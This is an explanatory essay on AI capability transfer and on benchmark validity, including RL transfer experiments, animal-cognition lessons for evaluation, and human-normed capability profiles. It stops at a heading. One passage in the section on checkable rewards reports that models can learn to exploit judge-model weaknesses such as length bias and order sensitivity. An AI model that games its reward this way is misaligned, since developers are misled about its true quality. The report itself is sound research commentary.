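Epoch AI analyzed its own benchmark data and found that the first principal component explained about half the variance, and all of its main weights were positive. A second component was on the borderline of passing parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weight to video understanding, visual prediction and very hard mathematics.

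The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a single underlying ability would have raised both skills.

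Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Many scores were missing, and the analysis estimated them from the five most similar models, which could make models from the same developer look more alike than they are. A second component is also compatible with considerable transfer between abilities.

Developers' spending is another clue. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, which are sets of tasks for a model to practise on. Paying for so many specialised tasks makes sense if each ability needs its own training, but it could also make sense if practice on one task helps with many others.

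Epoch AI suggests testing an unusual ability to see whether it follows the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks that top models fail may also attract more attention, which would make exceptions to the general factor seem more common than they are.

### Training one ability and testing others

Experiments can test transfer directly. Most of the recent ones use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training raises the probability of the kinds of answers that earn a reward. The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions.

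In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject, and tested them on four subjects. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
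| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any subject improved maths results almost as much as training on maths did, which looks like the deep world. Logic and puzzle results improved much only after training on the same subject, which looks more like the contingent world.

Some of the apparent transfer from maths training to science may just be practice at giving answers in the right form. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The models began at 8% to 11%, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Maths training raised the science score to only 19.6%, still below guessing.

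An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with more protection against this problem. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. They continued each run until accuracy levelled off, so that the models had time to learn the answer format. Maths, coding and science improved with training on other subjects, while logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output improved mainly with training on the same subject.

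Both groups suggest that the difference comes from *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. That text contains a lot of maths and far fewer logic puzzles. Later training on almost anything may help a model use the maths it already knows, but it has to learn logic puzzles from scratch. If so, a gain in maths after puzzle training doesn't show that puzzles teach maths.

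#### Evidence of broader transfer

Two other experiments found that training on games and puzzles can improve a model's maths. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, although it remained poor at the games. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model only puzzles in the last stages of training. They measured the share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. Imitating puzzle solutions raised this share by 7 percentage points, and ordinary reinforcement learning added another 6. Their full method raised what they call the model's ceiling on hard maths from 16% to 36%.

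In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B only on maths, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of a larger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6% and barely changed its instruction-following score, which went from 69.2% to 70.0%. Imitation lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the instruction-following score to 42.3%. Among more than 20 publicly available models, those that had learned maths through reinforcement learning also did better on other tasks than those that had learned it by imitation.

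#### The same training, different results

Later work shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer so well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took maths problems from Huan and colleagues' collection and used them to train both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google. These are some of the scores before and after training, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
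|---|---|---|
| Coding | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Questions in conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Planning improved in Qwen and got worse in Gemma, while tool use did the opposite. Even the Qwen results only partly match those of Huan and colleagues, who also found a gain in coding but did not find a loss in following instructions.

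Imitation did more damage here too, and Gemma got worse on every test outside maths. But after imitation, both models scored 0.0% on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements, where guessing should get about half right. A score that low suggests they no longer gave answers the test could grade, not that they had lost the ability.

The researchers explain the mixed results by separating a model's choice of strategy from how well it carries the strategy out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that worked on the training problems more common, and this preference carries over to problems that look similar. Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C on a new problem 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and training eliminates C, so that the shares of A and B become 62.5% and 37.5%. The chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B solves the problem, but falls from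 20% to zero if only C does. The model can therefore gain on one task and lose on another without learning or forgetting how to carry out any strategy.

Across 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question after training, down from 3.24 before. However, 12.7% of its answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Some of these strategies may be new, and others may be ones it rarely used before.

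The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its science score was 25.4%, compared with 38.3% after science alone. When they trained on maths first and then on science, the science score was 40.8%. In the mutualism model, abilities support each other with fixed strengths, but in this experiment the effect of one subject on the other depended on which came first.

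Neither Epoch AI's contingent world nor its deep world fits all of these results. Some training helps with very different tasks, which shouldn't happen in the contingent world, and some helps with one task while harming another, which shouldn't happen in the deep world. The experiments used fairly small models, trained for a short time after pretraining. They therefore leave out pretraining itself, which may matter most because broad abilities could develop together during that stage.

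Developers can improve many abilities together even if transfer between them is limited. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. However, the mixture contained six times as many problems, so the model needed more training.

### Checkable rewards and uneven profiles

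Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each answer. A program can compare a maths answer with the correct one or run code to see whether it works. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers usually need a second model as a judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes the weaknesses of such judges, which can favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options appear in a different order, and be fooled by a single word or symbol. As training continues, a model can learn to exploit these errors instead of giving better answers.

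This gives developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the gains transfer only partly to other tasks, models will become much better at the checkable ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports expert-level performance in some areas where answers are easy to check, and lists hard-to-verify tasks among the limitations of current systems.

A model can perform unevenly within a single task. According to *Right in the Right Way* (2026), training on checkable rewards makes answers more accurate but ignores or harms qualities that a program can't check.

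The subject of the training problems may matter less than the type of reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the two separately in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on chat requests, with another model as judge, improved maths and coding nearly as much as training on maths with an answer checker. But training with a checker produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the subject. This supports the idea that checkable rewards are a cause of unevenness, but also suggests that developers could reduce it with a good enough judge.

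AI models can be stronger at maths and coding than at other tasks without weakening the general factor in their scores, because a strength that all models share doesn't affect the correlations between scores on different tests. Those correlations would weaken only if some developers relied on checkable rewards much more than others.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes a different cause. It argues that models are weak at mental functions that shape human behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as judging one's own knowledge, remembering particular events and continuing to learn throughout life. Text records what people concluded, but often not how these functions helped them reach those conclusions. This missing information could explain some weaknesses that a shortage of checkable rewards wouldn't, such as failing to remember a fact from last week's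 conversation, since that kind of memory is easy to check.

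## Checking that a test score reflects the ability it names

A gap in a capability profile may come from the test rather than the model. For example, the models that scored below chance on science questions before their extra training may have known more science than their scores suggested. A low score from a test-taker that has the ability is a *false failure*, and a high score from one that lacks it is a *false success*. A test that produces fewer of these errors has higher *construct validity*, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it names.

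Psychologists who study animals and babies have dealt with both errors for more than a century, because their subjects can't explain how they reached an answer.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, a horse called Clever Hans was famous in Germany for solving arithmetic problems, telling the time and recognising playing cards. He answered by tapping a hoof. Some people suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could answer questions when the trainer was away, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

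The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out the real explanation in 1907. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when the person's expression changed slightly. Questioners did this without knowing it, and even Pfungst couldn't suppress it in himself.

A horse that could add and a horse that could read faces would both answer arithmetic questions correctly, so asking more questions would not have shown which ability the horse had. Pfungst had to create conditions in which the two would give different answers.

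The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends the same approach for AI in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk. She builds on advice from Michael Frank, Anna Ivanova and others. Frank, a developmental psychologist, compares language models to aliens and notes that his field already studies another alien intelligence, the human child. Mitchell's six principles are to watch for one's own tendency to see human traits in other things, to test rival explanations with control experiments, to vary the test items, to be curious about how a system reaches its answers, to separate competence from performance, and to analyse failures and value negative results.

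Mitchell illustrates the second with a dispute about babies. In 2007, researchers reported that babies as young as six months preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed the climber back down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, babies preferred the hinderer, and when both scenes had a bounce, babies had no preference. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. She thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI research.

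### Competence and performance

*Competence* is an ability a test-taker has, and *performance* is what it does on a particular test. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers disagreed, because a baby might know the toy is there but forget it, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

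Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives a more extreme example. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test that works well for people, partly because dogs can't read, and we would learn nothing from the result about how clever the dog is.

Language models can fail for similar reasons. Because a model assigns a probability to every sentence, researchers can check whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. They can also ask it to judge the grammar. According to Mitchell, a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that several small models gave the grammatical sentences higher probabilities but did badly when asked to judge them.

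Extra demands can also hide differences in the ability a test is meant to measure, because they act as a bottleneck, like the executive processes in process overlap theory. If a model fails 40% of a set of visual puzzles because it misreads the pictures, even perfect reasoning can't raise its score above 60%.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed the *null hypothesis* that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. If one species does worse than another on a task, the reason could be its senses, the movements the task requires, how hungry it is or how much it likes the reward. M. E. Bitterman had called such factors *contextual variables* in 1965.

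Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, reviewed the evidence that had accumulated since. Their clearest case is a matching task, in which an animal sees a sample picture and has to choose the same picture from a pair. It can do this with a general rule, "choose the one that matches", or by memorising what to do for each arrangement of pictures. With n pictures, there are n possible samples, n − 1 possible wrong choices and two sides on which the right choice can appear. The number of arrangements is therefore

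2n(n − 1)

Two pictures allow four arrangements, and three allow twelve. Researchers test whether an animal has learned the general rule by switching to new pictures, because only that rule still works on them.

Monkeys passed this test, but pigeons mostly failed it until researchers changed their training. The researchers made the pigeons peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared, which encouraged the birds to treat the sample as something separate to match. They also used three training pictures instead of two, which made memorising harder. After both changes, the pigeons matched new pictures as well as the monkeys had.

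Some successes were false too. Pigeons trained on red and green did fairly well when researchers switched to yellow and blue. This looked like evidence of a general rule, but the colours weren't really new to the pigeons, which tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green.

Macphail acknowledged that his hypothesis is hard to refute, because there is always another contextual variable to blame. Colombo and Scarf reply that some excuses are much more plausible than others. An apparatus that prevents an animal from seeing the picture properly is a good reason to doubt that a failure shows a lack of ability, but a slightly different picture size isn't. They agree with Macphail that the species they reviewed don't differ in kind, at least on the few well-studied abilities they chose. But they think species differ in degree, in how much an experimenter has to adjust the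 task before an animal succeeds.

The same measure would be useful for AI. One model might solve a problem from a plain request, and another only after an evaluator has tried twenty prompts. Both have the ability in some sense, but reporting only each model's best score would hide this difference.

### Steps for testing AI systems

An evaluator can begin by writing down several explanations for a good score and what each predicts. Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, illustrates this with a nineteenth-century story about a cat that opened a door by its latch. If the cat understood the mechanism, she should manage a slightly different door. If she was imitating people, she would need to have watched someone open it. If she had learned by trial and error, a new design would probably defeat her.

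Language models have passed a test of reasoning about beliefs in which a character sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The right answer is that the character expects chocolate. A model could answer correctly by following what the character knows, or by having read similar stories in training. In a control version, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn, but the models still answered chocolate. These were early language models, so the result is more useful as an example of a control than as a guide to current models.

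The transparent bag changes the right answer while leaving most of the story alone. Evaluators can also change a question's surface form, such as its wording or spacing, without changing the right answer. Voudouris cites a finding that extra white space in a prompt could change a model's answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from the academic benchmark MMLU lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The drop suggests that the models partly relied on familiar wording. However, exact wording matters a great deal in law, so some of the new versions may have been harder.

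Giving both the original and altered versions of a test to people helps show whether the altered version is harder for everyone or only for the models. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They rewrote the puzzles with a reordered alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the new versions about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse on them, so the extra difficulty was specific to the models.

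Comparisons with people also need matching conditions, which are hard to arrange. In ARC puzzles, the solver works out a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. People see the colours, but models usually receive the grids as numbers because they do much better that way. When Mitchell's group tested a simpler set, ConceptARC, one model proposed a rule based on the numerical values of the colour codes, which people never saw.

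People are inconsistent as well. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 70 people on everyday reasoning, then repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent. If a model gets four attempts at a question and each person gets one, the difference in their scores partly reflects the number of attempts.

#### Right answers and wrong answers

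Evaluators can learn more from a score by looking at how the test-taker reached individual answers. Monkeys and pigeons can learn equally well to touch five items in a fixed order. But when Colombo and Scarf compared results on pairs of items, monkeys did well on every pair, while pigeons were at chance on pairs without the first or last item. The pigeons seemed to have learned what to do at the ends of the list instead of the whole order.

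Mitchell's group asked for the rule as well as the finished grid on ConceptARC, and found that scores could both overstate and understate ability. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The AI models did so about 70% of the time, so nearly a third of their correct grids may not have shown the ability the puzzle was meant to test. Given images instead of numbers, the models solved few puzzles, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then misjudged something like the size of the grid.

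*TuringSpace* (2026) sorted three recent models' failures on interactive, on-screen spatial tasks by cause. Misreading the image caused 57.1% of the failures, and trouble operating the screen caused only 7.4%. Even on tasks that involved mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, misreading caused 35 of the 63 failures. If a profile listed scores on those tasks under "mental rotation", the failures it recorded would mostly reflect poor vision. Such failures are false if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but valid if it is meant to measure vision.

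Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 with official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Someone who answered every question correctly would score about 84% on that set.

### Transitive inference from pigeons to GPT-4o

If A beats B and B beats C, people tend to conclude that A would beat C. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*. To test pigeons for it, they reward them for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then show them B and D together for the first time. A always earned a reward and E never did, so pairs with either of them are easy. B and D each earned a reward in one pair but not in the other, so counting rewards doesn't favour either.

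Chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and pigeons have all chosen B at high rates, not far from those of young children. But they may not need an ordered list to do so. One explanation is that B gains some value from having appeared with A, which always paid. Another is that the animal treats the new pair as if it were B and C, C and D, or B and D, each a third of the time. In the first case it picks B, in the second it avoids D and so picks B, and in the third it guesses. It therefore chooses B with a probability of

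1/3 + 1/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6

or 83%, which is close to what many experiments have found. Methods may even differ within a species. According to Drake University's *relational learning* page, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired only those pigeons that weren't relying on reward values.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o several versions of the problem. In most of them, the prompt stated how neighbouring items compared, using "bigger" or the symbol ">", and the model then had to compare other pairs. In the last, the model learned by trial and feedback, as a pigeon would. These are the accuracies in the draft, *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*:

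| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single comparison of A with C, or of B with D | 100% |
| Seven animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven words, learned by trial and feedback | 40% |

The model couldn't have learned an order for random strings beforehand, so the 92% is good evidence that it used the stated comparisons. The comparisons in the reversed list contradict what the model had learned about animals, and the lower score suggests that this earlier learning interfered. People might make similar errors, but the experiment included no people.

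In the feedback version, GPT-4o learned each of the six neighbouring pairs within three to five trials, but then scored roughly at chance (50%) on new pairs. Rane and colleagues conclude that the model had no general ability to make transitive inferences.

The result has another explanation. The opening prompt described how the trials worked but didn't give a relation such as "bigger" between the words. Being the correct choice isn't necessarily transitive. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors. A careful reasoner who didn't know that the words had an order might therefore guess, so a language model could fail the task even if it can reason. A pigeon that learned reward values would pass the same task without reasoning.

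An evaluator could separate these explanations by telling the model that a hidden order determines the correct choices, without revealing the order. If the score then rose far above chance, the model had lacked information about the task, not the ability to infer. Evaluators would also need to test newer models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. *CheeseBench* (2026) continues this line of work by giving language models tasks from rodent laboratories, with a numerical reward as the only feedback.

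### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated attempts with small changes to the questions. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's *ceiling*, what it can do at least once in several attempts, from its *floor*, what it does every time. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly and makes k independent attempts, then

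chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and four attempts, the ceiling is 99.99% and the floor is 66%.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% on the ceiling measure, which allows four attempts. But on the floor measure, which requires correct answers to every question in a family on repeated attempts, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

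If the best models had the same 3% chance of an error on every question, just two attempts at each of the four questions in a family would produce a perfect record only 0.97⁸, or 78%, of the time. The actual figure is higher, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. The models also succeeded on those families at least some of the time, so they can do the task but don't do it reliably. Kelly and colleagues' distinction therefore resembles the one between competence and performance.

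A perfect score based on a model's best attempt can exaggerate its competence, though. If a counting question has four plausible answers, a model that guesses randomly among them will be right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time.

#### How easy questions can mislead

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the scores make failures on easy tasks look more common than they are.

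To call the floor low by human standards, we would also need to test people under the same rule. Someone who made careless slips on a random 2% of questions would get eight out of eight answers right only 85% of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so some concentration is expected. But if those 58% of questions produced at least 73% of the errors, their error rate was at least about twice that of text-only questions. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text, which makes sense if models reason from an image they have already misread.

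Other benchmarks support the finding that vision is a weak point. Models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Its designers removed ambiguous questions and checked that the image contained the evidence for each answer, which makes it less likely that models failed because they misunderstood the questions.

A floor also depends on how hard the tasks are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected benchmarks so that a perfect score was possible, then looked for the hardest mathematics test on which each model scored 100%. For each ability, a profile could therefore record both the hardest problems a model sometimes solves and the hardest it always solves.

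Which of the two matters depends on how people use the model. A mathematician who can check a proof automatically needs only one success in a thousand attempts. But an unsupervised agent that has to get twenty steps right in a row, with an independent 97% chance of success on each, will finish the task only about 54% of the time.

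## Profiles measured against human norms

A model that scores 80% on a vocabulary test and 60% on a picture test isn't necessarily better with words, because the picture test may be much harder. One way to put the scores on a common scale is to compare them with people's. The evaluator chooses a list of abilities, gives people and the model the same tests, and works out where the model's score falls among the human scores. The result can be in standard deviations:

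z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A model's score can also be expressed as a percentile, the share of people the model outscores. If human scores are normally distributed, a z-score of 1 is the 84th percentile and a z-score of 2 is the 98th.

Percentiles can't distinguish between two systems that both outscore everyone in the human sample. Measuring scores in standard deviations avoids this problem, but it magnifies small differences on tests where people's scores hardly vary. Suppose people average 98% on an easy test, with a standard deviation of two points. A model that scores 90% is four standard deviations below average. On a test with a standard deviation of twenty points, the same eight-point shortfall would be only 0.4 standard deviations.

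### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

*Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory*, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human abilities in three levels, with the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The arrangement comes mainly from factor analysis, which groups tests together if people's scores on them correlate closely. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, says CHC theory is widely regarded as the best-supported framework of its kind.

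Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call a system AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started from a list of 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones. Their version has ten domains, each worth ten points:

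| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, such as remembering a person the user introduced the day before. Developers often work around this weakness by letting a model refer to a very long record of earlier text. They also use web search to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds *capability contortions* and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

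Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let anyone judge whether a system can do them, so these scores aren't positions in a human distribution. Full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered every task on the list, which few adults would manage. Four points for vision and four for working memory may therefore be different distances from the human average. A model with full marks in mathematics could also be slightly or vastly better than the tasks require.

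#### Adding up the domains

The total treats a point in one domain as worth a point in any other. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that great strength in one domain can then hide complete failure in another. He replaces the ordinary average of the n domain scores with

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. In the version of the scores he used, GPT-5's ordinary average is 58%, but averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24%.

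The lower figure depends on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with 0.0001%, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had replaced its zero for memory storage with 1%, the result would have been 39%, although a tester could hardly tell those two levels of memory apart.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile. They point out that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

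### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of ten cognitive faculties, based on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

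This list would give a system a different profile than the CHC list would. It has separate entries for attention and metacognition but not for mathematics. *A Definition of AGI* makes speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

In their protocol, evaluators first test the system on private tasks that vary in difficulty and format, and independent auditors check both the tasks and the results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, with a measure of uncertainty.

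Deciding whether to allow tools during a test is difficult. A system that can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge may show only that it can search. But removing its tools would test something different from the product people use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give the human test-takers the same tools.

The claim that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half the sample is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. Suppose the faculties all correlate at 0.5 across people. Each person's score on a faculty is then the sum of a shared part and a specific part with equal variances. Someone falls below the median on every faculty only if the negative of the shared part is larger than all ten specific parts. These eleven values are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally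 likely to be the largest, and one person in eleven falls below the median on every faculty. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore beat only about 9% of people on all ten.

The paper contains only hypothetical profiles, because good tests don't yet exist for many of the listed abilities. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which it described as having the largest gaps in testing.

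### Wechsler tests and successive models

Some human tests already have norms. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, for six models from 2023 and 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. The average person scores 100 on each part, with a standard deviation of 15.

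| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

All six models scored well above the human average on working memory and below it on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns. Five scored as low as the bottom 1% of people on perceptual reasoning.

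The working-memory scores are hard to compare with people's. A person taking the test hears a list of digits once and has to remember it. A model that receives the digits in a written prompt can refer back to them, so a high score needn't mean it has a good memory in the human sense.

Many scores were at or near the top or bottom of the Wechsler scale, so the researchers built nine harder tests with 428 questions. The memory tests, for example, use sequences of up to 1,600 items. These are the percentages of correct answers for six Gemini models on four of the tests:

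| Gemini model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing patterns | Finding what is missing from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

The two algebra tests use the same equations. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise that models learned to solve the written version sooner, and suggest that an architectural limitation may be holding back visual reasoning. But the gap between the two scores shrank from 33 points in Gemini 1.5 Pro to nothing in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 38 of the 39 questions right on each version. The researchers also call progress on visual organisation largely stagnant, although the score for finding missing parts rose from 53% to 80%, and almost all of that gain came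 after Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The new tests have no human norms, because the researchers used earlier models as the reference. The table therefore shows how quickly each score rose, but not whether 80% on the picture test is a good or bad score for a person, or whether the newest model is still uneven by human standards.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a single number for the unevenness of a human-normed profile. They convert each score to a z and *clip* it, which means replacing anything above a limit C with C and anything below −C with −C. Their *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

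J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N )

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the clipped values. A system that is two standard deviations better than people on every task has an index of 0, as does one that is two standard deviations worse.

Their example uses the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. AIME contestants average 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, which gives −1.02. With two tasks, the index is half the gap:

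(1.99 + 1.02)/2 = 1.50

Gemini 3 Pro's values are 2.29 and 0.47, so its index is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. It improved at both tasks, but more at the weaker one.

Morris and colleagues present this to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two benchmarks. If the two abilities correlated at 0.3 across people, as in the earlier example, a gap like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be rare, but about one person in eight would have one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's.

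#### The choice of tasks

Suppose a profile has two groups of tasks, with the same z on every task within a group. If a share p of the tasks belongs to one group,

J = gap × √(p(1 − p))

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of 3.01 gives an index of 1.50 with one mathematics task and one visual task, but 0.90 with nine mathematics tasks and one visual task. Adding eight mathematics tasks would therefore lower the index as much as the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro did.

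A test's maximum score also affects the index. The AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible z is (15 − 6.24)/3.5 = 2.50, compared with 1.57 on the puzzles. A system that answered everything correctly would have an index of 0.47 because of these limits, whatever its abilities. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics, so its visual score had more room to rise. Some of the apparent smoothing may come from this limit.

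The label "visual reasoning" is also doubtful here, because models usually receive ARC puzzles as numbers. A test with real images might have produced a larger gap.

#### The clipping limit and the human baseline

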